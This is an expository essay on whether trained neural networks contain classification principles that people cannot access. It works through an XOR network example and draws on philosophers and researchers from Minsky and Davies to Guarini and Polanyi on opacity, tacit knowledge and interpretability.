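# Do trained neural networks hold principles that people cannot access?

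## The claim and what "access" can mean

An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs by passing signals through many simple units. Engineers build such networks to classify things, such as tissue samples as healthy or cancerous, or photographs by whose face is in them. Nobody writes down the rule for classifying them. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives mostly the right answers on a set of examples. If training goes well, the network also does well on new cases. Since at least 1990, writers on these systems have concluded from this that the weights hold the principles by which the network classifies, and that people, including the network's designers, have no access to those principles.

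A principle, or rule, here means a general statement of which features of an input decide its class, and how. For example, "Cells with enlarged, irregular nuclei are cancerous" is a principle, whether or not it is true. A list of ten thousand labeled cell images is not a principle, because it gives the class of each image without the features that decide it.

### How a feedforward network works

The simplest kind of neural network is the feedforward network, in which signals pass through layers from input to output and never loop back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes three classes of unit: input units receive the data, output units hold the result, and hidden units sit between them. Each hidden or output unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight on that connection, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the total. In the simplest version,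 the unit "fires" (outputs 1) if the total exceeds a set threshold and outputs 0 otherwise. A negative weight allows one unit to lower another's total. A unit's activation is its value for a given input.

A complete example needs only two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1.

- Hidden unit A fires when x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5.
- Hidden unit B fires when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5.
- The output unit fires when A − B exceeds 0.5.

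There are only four possible inputs, so the whole behaviour of this network fits in a small table.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | A | B | A − B | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the rule "one or the other, but not both", which logicians call exclusive or, or XOR. The rule isn't written anywhere in the network. A file storing the network would contain only six weights (five of them 1, one of them −1) and three thresholds. Still, a reader can work out the rule from those nine numbers without much trouble. A fires when the sum of the inputs exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when at least one input is 1. B fires when the sum exceeds 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are 1. A − B exceeds 0.5 only when A fires and B does not, which means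 that at least one input is 1 but not both.

The rule lies in how the nine numbers relate to one another, not in any single one of them. Raising B's threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 means B never fires, so the network computes plain "or" instead. Lowering it to 1.2 doesn't change what the network computes.

The network needs its hidden units because no single threshold unit can compute XOR. Suppose one could, with weights w1 and w2 and threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t is at least 0. It must fire when only one input is 1, so w1 and w2 each exceed t. But then w1 + w2 exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1, where XOR is 0.

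In this example a person chose the jobs of A and B, but nobody assigns the units' jobs in a trained network. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a network that tells male from female faces, with one input unit for the brightness of each pixel and two output units. The weights start at random values. The trainer shows the network a labelled face, compares its output with the label, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer to the label, and repeats the process with the next face. Training typically takes hundreds of thousands of rounds. Backpropagation is the most widely used procedure for finding the direction in which to shift each weight, including the weights of hidden units.

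One correction to a single unit illustrates training. Suppose the unit outputs the weighted total of its inputs. (Trainers use smoother functions than a hard threshold, which would not show whether a small change had helped.) Its two weights are 0.2 and 0.4 and both inputs are 1, so the output is 0.6. The label calls for 1, so the error is 0.4. A common training rule changes each weight by a small fraction of the error, here a tenth, times the signal on that connection. Both weights go up by 0.04, and the output on the same example rises to 0.68. The rule makes no reference to noses, jawlines or any other feature of a face, so if the trained network does rely on jawlines, someone has to discover that afterwards.

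Large language models fit the same description, with one addition. Most are transformers, a type of network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Within a transformer's layers, each position in the text can draw on values from earlier positions, but values move only from lower layers to higher ones, so the network runs feedforward for each token it produces. The loop is outside the network, where each new token is added to the text and the next pass takes the longer text as input.

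### The claim in print

Andreas Matthias gives one of the strongest versions of the claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He first contrasts neural networks with expert systems, an older kind of AI program that draws conclusions from explicit if-then rules. An expert system that diagnoses motor faults, for example, stores its knowledge as distinct, almost linguistic symbols, so a person can inspect them at any time and correct any wrong rules. Matthias concedes that the programmer still gives up some control, because the system searches for deductions in an order the programmer may not know. He thinks this matters little as long as people can check the facts and rules.

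Matthias argues that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned that a person could check. It has a matrix of weights, "possibly very large", which a person can no longer interpret directly. He concludes, "Neural networks are, owing to the principles of their architecture, black boxes." People can feed in test patterns and watch the output, but they cannot look at the information stored inside. Nor can they see what information is missing, which he thinks is the more important limit. He compares this with how people assess one another, using examinations and psychological tests because nobody can look into another person's head. He adds that a trainer need not be able to state the distinction that the network learns. For example, reading distorted printed characters is almost trivial for a network, but it is very hard to write an algorithm for it. If a network goes on learning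 while in service, even indirect checking is incomplete, because the stored information keeps changing. He then argues from these limits that nobody can justly bear responsibility for what such machines do.

Matthias attributes the black box to the network's architecture. If that were the reason, size and effort would make no difference, and the nine-number XOR network would be a black box too. It is not one, because comparing its thresholds with the possible sums was enough to work out the meanings of A and B above, without any test patterns. So the claim cannot be true of feedforward networks in general. It has to rest on something that large trained networks have and this one lacks, such as size or the way training spreads information across the weights. Matthias hints at size when he writes "possibly very large", but he does not base his argument on it.

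His point about missing information is stronger, at least against anyone who relies on tests alone. Four runs cover every possible input to the XOR network, but a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2 to the power 784 possible versions, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of these, and a blind spot can lie anywhere in the rest.

Fourteen years earlier, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had named this difficulty the "Problem of Opacity" and ranked it the most serious limitation of networks. He wrote in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990, often dated to its 1991 reprint in *AI Magazine*) that the knowledge in a network's numerical coefficients "is not accessible outside that net". Minsky was mainly concerned with how one part of a mind could use what another part had learned, although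 out of context the quotation sounds like Matthias. He suspected that brains never solved the problem and instead evolved a way around it, in which some subsystems build rough models of others, mostly by observing their behavior from outside.

Minsky also conceded, in a passage that quotations of the remark tend to leave out, that an outside system might in principle model a network accurately by forming and testing hypotheses about its internal structure. He doubted that the result would be worth having, since an accurate model that merely repeated the network would be redundant. A rougher model, in concepts the observer already had, would be simpler and more useful. He attributed the inaccessibility to distributed representation, in which a piece of knowledge is spread over many weights, none of which means much alone. The more distributed the knowledge, the harder it is for anything outside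 the network to pick out its parts and reason about them.

A cruder complaint came from A. K. Dewdney, best known for his "Computer Recreations" column in *Scientific American* (American Scientist, 1998). Dieter Britz notes in a review that Dewdney's 1997 book on bad science, *Yes, We Have No Neutrons*, groups neural networks with N-rays and cold fusion. The objection people usually attribute to Dewdney is that training produces an unreadable table of numbers with no value to science. Roger Bridgman's reply is that an unreadable table that a useful machine could read would still be worth having. Both the objection and the reply circulate mostly at second hand. On this reading, the two positions hardly conflict, because Dewdney wants the network to teach people something and Bridgman is content if it works.

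### Two claims in one

The statement "The weights hold principles that people cannot access" combines the claim that the weights contain principles with the claim that people cannot get them out, and either claim can be false on its own.

A network that answers well may not be following a general rule. It may instead have something closer to a large store of resemblances. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that ordinary categories resist strict definition (a tiger is a large black and orange feline, except that some tigers are albino) and that networks suit such categories because they pick up statistical patterns that are very hard to express as exact rules. If a given network sorts its inputs this way, people fail to find its rule because it has none, not because they lack access to it.

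Even good evidence about a network's behaviour can leave open whether it holds a principle. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs. During training it produced forms like "broked", much as children do when they overapply the "-ed" rule, which made it look as if the network had learned the rule. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that it did badly on some regular verbs that were new to it, which would be odd if it had the rule. Both sides were arguing from the network's outputs, and neither observation settles what its weights contain.

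The second claim is weak in a different way, because "access" can mean too many things. Matthias clearly does not deny that a designer who holds the weights can print out every one of them. He denies some further kind of access, but he could mean any of several. The literature has no settled names for the different kinds, so this report calls them inspection, recovery, survey and use.

### Four levels of access

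**Inspection** means having all the weights and being able to run the network on any input. A designer who holds the weights can always do this, but a customer who queries a company's network over the internet usually can't. The designer can also record the activation of every hidden unit, alter one weight, and run the same input again to see what changes. Matthias's comparison with other people's heads fails here, because no examiner can do that to a student.

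**Recovery** is deriving a description from the network that matches what the network does. The usual measure of the match is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the description gives the same answer as the network. "One or the other, but not both" has a fidelity of 100 per cent to the XOR network. Plain "or" matches the network on three of the four inputs, so its fidelity is 75 per cent. For a network that takes images as input, people can only estimate fidelity from a sample.

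High fidelity leaves a gap, however, which *Connectionism Reconsidered* illustrates with multiplication. Most people learn the column method at school. Pocket calculators, on that paper's account, use a method called multiplication à la russe, which is easier to build into circuits. To multiply 13 by 24 this way, keep halving 13 (dropping remainders) while doubling 24:

| Halve | Double | Keep? |
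| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 24 | yes, 13 is odd |
| 6 | 48 | no |
| 3 | 96 | yes, 3 is odd |
| 1 | 192 | yes, 1 is odd |

Adding the kept numbers gives 24 + 96 + 192 = 312, the same as the school method. Someone who described the calculator as doing column multiplication would have perfect fidelity even though they had the method wrong. Matching the answers is the weaker kind of recovery. The stronger kind also gets the steps right, which requires looking inside the system.

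**Survey** also requires the description to be short enough for a person to take in as a whole. Without such a limit, recovery is easy, because anyone with the weights can write out the network's arithmetic and call it a description. This description is perfectly faithful but explains no more than the weights do, which is the redundancy that worried Minsky.

The length of a description depends as much on its language as on the thing described. Minsky gives an example from logic. In a standard logical form, a string of "ands" joined by "ors", the condition "at least two of A, B, C and D" becomes AB or AC or AD or BC or BD or CD, which obscures the simple idea behind it. The same form needs 184,756 groups of ten letters each to express "at least ten of twenty", while a single threshold unit needs only twenty weights of 1 and a threshold of 9.5. The weights here are far easier to read than the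 explicit symbols, which is awkward for a contrast like Matthias's, in which people can check symbols but not weights. Minsky concluded that symbolic systems also become opaque whenever the notation breaks a structure into pieces too small to mean anything.

**Use** means that a person can apply the principle to new cases without the network. A person may be able to survey a principle but not use it. For example, "Cancerous if the texture score of the nucleus exceeds 0.37" is short enough for anyone to grasp, but a pathologist at a microscope cannot work out a texture score by eye. Use also does not require survey. A person might learn to predict a network's outputs by studying them, as children learn the past tense, and still be unable to state any rule.

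*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) draws a related distinction between knowing how to do something, an idea it takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and knowledge that comes with a rationale. It argues that deep networks produce the first but, because they are opaque, do not in general produce the second, though there may be special cases. An operator who presses a button and gets a correct diagnosis has gained a capability, but would lose it without the network, so this does not count as use in the sense meant here.

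The older statements concern different kinds of access. Matthias accepts that people can inspect a network but denies that they can recover its principles, except for what they can infer from tests. Minsky allows that recovery may be possible but doubts that it would be worth the trouble without a description in familiar concepts, which is closer to a worry about survey. Dewdney's complaint, if the usual version of it is fair, concerns use. Evidence that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others.

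The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, writing on computer simulation, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its results. The opacity is "essential" if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time, so the same network can be opaque to one person but not another, or opaque this year but not next. Matthias's version places the opacity in the architecture, so it does not allow for this variation. Humphreys's "essential" opacity comes closest to a permanent failure of survey, in which a process has too many relevant steps for any human mind to hold. *Epistemic Opacity*, a University of Cape Town thesis, suggests that opacity may simply be expected of complex systems, since people struggle to understand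 modern networks in much the way they struggle to understand brains.

Kathleen Creel separates three kinds of transparency in computer systems. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm that the whole system carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Designers of a trained network can have much of the structural and run kinds, because they wrote the code and can log every activation. Inspection gives them roughly this much. They may lack functional transparency, because they know the training procedure but not necessarily the algorithm it produced. Knowing that algorithm would take recovery and, for a person, survey as well. Use has no counterpart among Creel's three kinds, since a person could understand a system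 completely and still need the machine to run the computation.

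## Whether a trained network contains a principle at all

A trained network that classifies well might contain a principle that produces its answers, or its answers might only conform to one, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which. A planet's motion conforms to Kepler's laws, but the laws aren't stored in the planet. An expert system for motor faults stores its rules as entries in a file, and if an engineer deletes one, the diagnoses that depended on it change.

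Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that correctly sorts photographs of cats and dogs. Its behaviour conforms to the rule "pointy ears mean cat, floppy ears mean dog", but it may conform equally well to "slitted pupils mean cat, round pupils mean dog". A photograph of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule matches the network's behaviour. That rule would still only describe the network's outputs, and it might not correspond to anything inside the network.

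Budding recounts a case that Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019, in which an image classifier labelled horses correctly because the horse pictures in its training set carried a watermark. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the tests didn't expose the problem. A rule about the shape of horses would have described the classifier's answers very well but played no part in producing them.

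### Davies's criterion

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a way to tell the two situations apart without requiring the rule to be written out anywhere. On his account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal cause is responsible for the system's behavior in all the cases the rule covers. He calls this property causal systematicity.

The idea goes back to an example that Gareth Evans gave in 1981. Imagine a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred possible sentences. One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has learned what each name and predicate means and combines them. Both understand all hundred sentences, so no test of understanding can tell them apart. But suppose each loses a little memory. The first speaker may lose a single sentence. If the second loses a name, all ten sentences that contain it are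 lost together, because they all depended on the same piece of knowledge.

By Davies's criterion, the XOR network described earlier contains the rule "if exactly one input is 1, output 1". A lookup table that lists the output for each of the four possible inputs doesn't, although the rule has a fidelity of 100 per cent to both systems. The rule covers two cases, and in the table each has its own row, so corrupting one row leaves the other unchanged. In the network, both cases make hidden unit A fire while B stays silent, and both reach the output through the connection from A. Reducing the weight on that connection from 1 to 0.4 changes both answers to 0.

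Larger networks are harder to judge, partly because all of a network's outputs come from the same weights, which makes the whole network a common cause of everything it does. If a common cause were enough for a network to contain a rule, every network would contain every rule it conformed to. Davies rules this out by adding further conditions, which Budding lists as semantic description, syntactic structure and causal systematicity. Roughly, it must be possible to say what the system's states stand for, the inputs that fall under the rule must share some physical property, and that property must be what activates the common mechanism.

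Davies thought that networks of any complexity fail his criterion. When a network spreads its representations over many units, the effect of one feature inside it can depend on which other features are present, so there may be no single mechanism that the feature engages every time. Oddly, his verdict puts a distributed network in the same class as a lookup table, even though a network can give the right answer for an input that was not in its training data, while a table has no row for an input it doesn't list. Something in the network must account for this ability. Perhaps the criterion should allow for degrees, so that a mechanism that covers most of a rule's cases counts for more than one that covers a few.

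Budding argues that large language models meet the conditions. Transformers convert each word into the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, so all inputs about Paris, for example, start with something physical in common. As evidence that some models go on to use a common mechanism, she cites 2022 work by Meng and colleagues, who located what looked like the stored fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and changed the city to Berlin. The model then also answered related prompts as if the tower were in Berlin. For example, it described a walk to the tower that passes the Brandenburg Gate.

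If every prompt about the tower had its own separate store, a single edit shouldn't have had this effect. Editing is therefore the right type of test, and a better one than watching outputs. But Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and a successful edit shows only that a place in the network *can* control the answer, not that the original fact was kept there and nowhere else. The edit also concerned a fact about one tower, which is very different from a principle of classification.

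Budding distinguishes two ways a rule or structure might be inaccessible. A rule may be tacit only in the sense that people need tools and a good deal of interpretation to find it, or a structure may guide the system's behaviour although nobody could describe its meaning even in principle. The second possibility largely undermines the claim that networks hold inaccessible principles, because a principle is a general *statement* of which features decide a class. If no statement could describe the structure, it isn't a principle, and it is misleading to say that people are shut out from one. Budding adds that a structure may resist description in everyday words and still have a description in a technical vocabulary, so when nobody can say what a structure means, the reason is often that people don't yet have the right concepts.

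### Laws, but not in familiar concepts

In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky hypothesized that complete and precise descriptions of neural networks are generally manageable only at the level of single units' activations, which he called subconceptual. At the conceptual level, people talk about cups, coffee and voltages. Each concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. In Smolensky's view, rules that use ordinary concepts only approximate what the network does, much as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

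An example he used in those years shows the problem with the concepts. Subtracting a network's pattern for an empty cup from its pattern for a cup of coffee should leave a pattern that represents coffee. In a way it does, but it represents coffee as found in a cup, a hot brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the pattern for an empty can from the pattern for a can of coffee leaves a pattern closer to one for dry granules. The coffee patterns resemble one another, but they need not all share any single component. A rule about coffee would then lack the shared physical property that Davies requires.

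Smolensky still saw a use for rules in describing networks. He discussed a model that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as whether the current rises or falls when a resistance goes up. No part of the model states Ohm's law. Its hidden units stand for particular combinations of changes that the law permits, such as "resistance up, current down, voltage the same". The model isn't a feedforward network, since signals pass back and forth between its units until they settle. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time to settle, it behaves as though it contained the law. Given too little time, or a question with no consistent answer, it violates Ohm's law and satisfies as many of the small constraints as it can. Saying that the model "knows Ohm's law" is therefore right about most of what it does, but wrong about the rest and about how it does it. This limits how exact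 a principle in familiar terms can be, but it doesn't show that there is no principle.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson made a similar proposal around the same time under the name "representations without rules". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accepted that networks contain real representations but denied that these enter into exact rules like the steps of a program. In their view, networks follow "soft laws", which hold for the most part. Kenneth Aizawa objected in 1994 that if a network's states can be described as representations, someone can always construct exact rules that fit. That is true, but one way to guarantee a fit is to write a separate rule for every case, which produces a lookup table. Marcello Guarini replied in 2001 that Aizawa's constructions miss the point if one cares about the notions of rule-following that are useful for modelling thought.

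### A belief that nobody can locate

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a more radical conclusion in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They trained a small feedforward network, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to judge whether sixteen statements such as "dogs have fur" were true or false. Then they trained a second network on the same statements plus one more, "fish have eggs". If a network stored each statement separately, the second should look like the first with something added. Instead, they found differences in many of the weights and could not identify any group of weights that held the extra statement.

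Ramsey and colleagues challenged the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs. When we say that John went to the kitchen because he believed there was beer in the fridge, we single out one belief. John also believes there is milk in the fridge, but that isn't why he went. In explaining his action this way, we assume that beliefs are separate enough for one to cause an action while another does not. In the trained network, every weight may contribute to every answer, so it makes little sense to ask which stored statement produced a given output. Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human brains work like this, beliefs do not exist.

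If no part of a network holds "fish have eggs", then perhaps no part holds a principle of classification such as "enlarged, irregular nuclei are cancerous" either. But comparing two trained networks gives only weak evidence that the extra statement has no location. Networks that start from different random weights end up with different weights even when they learn exactly the same statements, so a difference spread over the whole network may not come from the extra statement. A better test would alter one network in various ways and check whether any alteration removed that statement but left the others intact.

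The philosopher Andy Clark replied that Ramsey and colleagues were looking at the wrong level. His main example was NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn written English into speech sounds. Nobody could tell what the network knew by reading its weights, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg recorded the activations of all the hidden units each time it turned a letter into a sound, averaged these for each letter-sound pairing, and grouped the averages by similarity. The vowels fell into one large cluster and the consonants into another, with similar consonants such as "p" and "b" close together. The vowel category showed up only as a characteristic pattern across all the hidden units, not in any single unit.

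Clark also pointed out that versions of NETtalk that started from different random weights ended with different weights but very similar clusters. They would seem to have little in common if compared weight by weight, which is the sort of comparison Ramsey and colleagues had made. Later work supports him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Laakso and Cottrell found in 2000 that even networks with different structures develop strongly similar activation patterns when they learn the same task. Nicholas Shea argued in 2007 that clusters, not individual activations or units, carry a network's representations.

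Ramsey and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They said that a belief lasts for years, while a pattern of activation is gone as soon as the next input arrives. The network can be said to have a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, but that disposition depends on the same weights as all its others. This is a fair point about beliefs as they define them. It is less damaging to principles, because a principle of classification only has to apply when there is something to classify. The clusters also affect the output. The output units of a network like NETtalk receive only the hidden activations, so where a pattern falls among the others determines the answer.

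Clusters can reveal a category such as "vowel", but a rule specifies what to do with a category. Knowing that a network groups its inputs in a recognisable way gives a person the terms for stating a principle, but the principle itself may still be missing.

Other philosophers thought that the argument set too strict a standard for what counts as a belief. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, defended everyday psychology against the threat of connectionism while accepting that everyday psychology is a theory about the inner causes of behaviour. If a belief needs less structure, a network can more easily have one, and the same is true of principles. A distributed network can't meet the requirement that each be a separate sentence stored in a separate place. Davies's requirement of a common cause is weaker, and it can be tested.

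### Fitting without a rule

A network might also do well without any general rule if it has seen enough examples. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that modern networks, and probably brains, work this way. They distinguish interpolation, which is predicting new cases that lie among the old ones, from extrapolation, which is predicting cases that lie beyond them. Only extrapolation needs the underlying rule, because a network can interpolate by filling in sensibly between neighbouring examples.

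They demonstrate this with the sine function. Their network had one input unit, three hidden layers of 300 units each and one output unit, for a total of 180,600 weights. They trained it on 10,000 points of a slightly noisy sine wave, with x between −5 and 5, and tested it on new points between −15 and 15. Its predictions closely matched the true curve inside the training range but were badly wrong outside it. A sine function with a single adjustable number would have been right everywhere.

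Next they replaced the wave with a fixed random curve that followed no formula, and gave the same network 30,000 points of it across the wider range. The network learned that too and predicted new points accurately, even though there was no principle for it to find. They accept that one could say the first network had "implicitly" learned the sine function within its range. But they think this would be misleading, because anything in the network that resembles a sine wave is there only because they put a sine wave into the data.

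The experiment shows that accurate answers to new cases don't prove that a network contains a general rule. This network's predictions fail beyond x = 5, so it doesn't contain the principle "y is the sine of x", but it may still contain a narrower one. Hasson and colleagues judged the network by its predictions, which alone can't show whether a common mechanism handles, for example, all the peaks inside the training range.

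An earlier experiment found a similar limit in a richer, language-based task. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) trained recurrent networks on commands such as "jump around left". The networks correctly interpreted "jump around right", which had never appeared in training, but did very poorly when the test commands were longer, or even shorter, than those in training. These networks were small by today's standards, so their failures are weak evidence about what current language models can do. But the results show that a network can recombine familiar parts in a rule-like way without having learned the rule that a person would have learned from the same examples.

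The other main example in Hasson and colleagues' paper is FaceNet, a face recognition network from 2015 with up to 140 million weights. Its training set contained 200 million photographs of 8 million people. The network converts each photograph from 145,200 pixel values into a list of 128 numbers, so that photographs of the same person get similar lists. It can do this even for people who were not in the training set. Hasson and colleagues attribute its success to the training set's dense coverage of faces. They predict that the same network would be poor at recognising East Asian faces if the trainers had left them out.

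But "interpolation" explains less here than it does for the sine wave, where anyone can see which points on the number line are neighbours. Two photographs of one woman, one in sunlight and one in shadow, may be further apart in raw pixel values than photographs of two different women in the same light. FaceNet has to move the first pair together and the second pair apart before interpolation can work. The interesting question is whether the way it determines which faces are near each other follows principles that can be stated. Hasson and colleagues warn against reading too much into the 128 numbers, since they reflect the structure of real faces as much as anything about the network. That seems right, but a principle of classification is supposed to reflect the structure of the things it classifies.

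### Short recipes and long results

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, contrast the code that defines and trains an object-recognition network with the trained network itself. The code can take fewer than a hundred lines, and students can read and understand it. The trained network has millions of weights, and although its makers can inspect every one, they can't say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people currently understand such networks best through how the networks learn.

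They explain the difficulty in terms of compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. Go seems to have no such short list. Centuries of instruction books haven't produced one, and however many rules a player adopts, the ones left out still matter a good deal. They think a network that recognises objects is similarly hard to compress because the world is full of particulars. Adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns carry them, and that one in a famous song is red, and none of these facts follows from anything else. At the time of writing, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the compressed versions.

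Their own example of Go counts somewhat against the idea that the unwieldy information comes from a complicated world. AlphaZero, a later program, learned Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its training program and random seed would in principle be enough to regenerate its weights, so in the strict mathematical sense those weights compress very well. But the compressed version doesn't help a person who wants to know why the program chooses a particular move, because getting from the short description to the move requires repeating an enormous computation. People want a description that is short and that they can also follow to the answer.

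A network may contain principles even if no short description of the whole network exists. Nobody can shorten a country's laws to a page, but most of the individual laws are easy enough to read. A network that recognises thousands of kinds of object could likewise contain many modest rules and no grand one. Lillicrap and Kording's argument counts against a person being able to take in the whole network, but it has little bearing on whether the network contains principles. Conversely, a short description may fit what a network does even if the network doesn't contain the principles described. For example, a network trained on tic-tac-toe might play perfectly by some roundabout method and contain nothing like the three rules.

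They allow that people may one day find an "intermediate language" that describes trained networks compactly. The test they suggest is whether engineers could use it to write a strong Go program or image classifier directly, without training. They also consider the possibility that someone will prove this sort of understanding impossible.

### Moral cases as a test

Moral philosophers disagree about whether good judgement needs principles. Generalists, who stress the importance of principles, and particularists, who play it down, have both appealed to neural networks. Jonathan Dancy, a prominent and radical particularist, holds that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one situation may count for nothing, or even count against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but Dancy says it stops being a reason if I find out that you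 stole the book from the library. This view can make it seem mysterious how anyone learns to judge new cases. Dancy suggested that neural networks could help to explain it, since they learn to classify from examples without being given principles.

The XOR network shows that Dancy is right that a feature's contribution can reverse with its surroundings, even in a network with only nine numbers. Switching x2 from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1 when x1 is 0, but from 1 to 0 when x1 is 1. This couldn't happen without hidden units, because each input would always push the total in the same direction. But the XOR network also has a short and exact principle, "one or the other, but not both". So when a feature's effect depends on context, there can still be a principle, but it has to mention the context.

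Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion by building such networks and having them classify simple cases as morally acceptable or not. In each case, one person kills another or lets them die, with a motive or consequence attached, such as self-defence or making money. In an article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* (2006), he concluded that a network might well classify cases without explicitly consulting any principle, but he thought *re*classifying them was different. People often revise a moral judgement by comparing the case with a contrasting one and looking for a relevant difference. If they find none, they have to change one of the verdicts. Guarini argued that principles best explain this process, since naming the relevant difference means saying that features of that sort matter.

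In a later paper, *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) looks inside the networks. He treats the activations of the hidden units as a space in which each case is a point and similar cases lie near each other, much as Clark does with NETtalk. Guarini used a new visualisation technique to study how the trained network had arranged its cases, and he interprets the arrangement using contributory standards, under which a feature counts for or against an act without settling the matter. Self-defence is a counterexample to the total standard "killing is impermissible", but not to the contributory standard "that an act kills someone counts against it", because something else can outweigh the killing.

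Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) gives a key role to standards that are "surveyable", meaning limited in length and complexity. Guarini also doubts that Dancy's version of particularism can account for how people judge cases to be more or less alike along several dimensions. Killing for money, for example, resembles killing for revenge in one respect and letting someone die for money in another. Contributory standards are attempts to put these dimensions into words, and Dancy's version has no place for them.

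An analyst looked inside a network that people had put forward as a model of judgement without principles, and found short standards helpful in explaining what it had learned. These standards need not be crude, because Guarini allows for reasons whose force depends on a few other features of the case. Such reasons lie between features that always count the same way and Dancy's position, in which everything may depend on everything else.

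Guarini used simple recurrent networks, a design that Jeffrey Elman introduced. Such a network processes a case one piece at a time. After each piece, it saves the values of its hidden units and feeds them back in with the next piece, which gives it a rudimentary memory. A feedforward network would have to receive the whole case at once. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a recurrent network that processes five pieces does the same arithmetic as a feedforward network with five stages that all use the same weights. Still, the pattern that "kills" produces in the hidden units depends on what came before it, so contextual effects of Dancy's type could easily arise. This makes it somewhat more significant that an orderly arrangement by contributory standards appeared anyway.

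The finding calls for caution because the networks were small and the cases came from a short list of ingredients. Hasson and colleagues' remark about the sine wave also applies. Whoever labelled the cases as acceptable or unacceptable presumably had contributory standards in mind, and the network may only be reproducing them. That would make the finding unsurprising, though not false. A rule learned from labels is still a rule the network contains, provided that the rule causes the network's outputs. A map of the hidden units can't establish this causal role without interventions like the weight change in the XOR network.

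Guarini also says that the network can't state its reasons, to itself or to anyone else. He calls them implicit reasons, and suggests that some higher process could use the arrangement of cases to reason from one to another. This is close to Minsky's worry about how one part of a mind could use what another part had learned.

### People who cannot state their own rules

People are often in the same position as Guarini's network. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and his first example was recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers without knowing how. Polanyi had discussed cycling in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, and Polanyi wrote that, for a given angle of unbalance, the sharpness of the resulting curve is inversely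 proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists conform to something like this formula without having heard of it, and learning it wouldn't help anyone stay upright.

Polanyi and Davies use "tacit knowledge" in slightly different senses. Polanyi was describing a skill that a person has but can't put into words, while Davies was describing a cause inside a system, which might be there whether or not the system has language. A cyclist who conforms to the formula for keeping balance may contain nothing that corresponds to it, just as a planet contains nothing that corresponds to Kepler's laws.

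The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people who give reasons for their choices may give the wrong ones. In one of the studies in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), they asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Position made a large difference, with 12 per cent choosing the leftmost pair, 17 and 31 per cent the next two, and 40 per cent the rightmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when the experimenters raised the possibility. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in such situations offer a plausible cause for their choice, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing the true one.

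Other psychologists thought this went too far. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that reports can be accurate when people describe what they are attending to while they do a task, and go wrong mainly when people have to reconstruct or theorise afterwards. Someone doing long division aloud can describe the steps fairly well, but someone explaining why they preferred a pair of stockings is not a good witness to the reasons. So people have patchy access to their own procedures, and their confidence is a poor guide to where the gaps are.

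Such findings extend the claim about inaccessible principles from networks to people, so the problem isn't peculiar to machines. They also rule out arguing directly from "it can't state a rule" to "it has no rule". Native English speakers say "big red ball" and reject "red big ball", though many have never noticed that there is a rule. Defenders of neural networks sometimes use these findings to suggest that opacity is nothing to worry about, since everyone already trusts doctors and drivers who can't fully explain themselves. But a radiologist's inability to say how she spots a tumour gives nobody access to what a network does with the same image, so the findings don't refute the claim that networks hold inaccessible principles.

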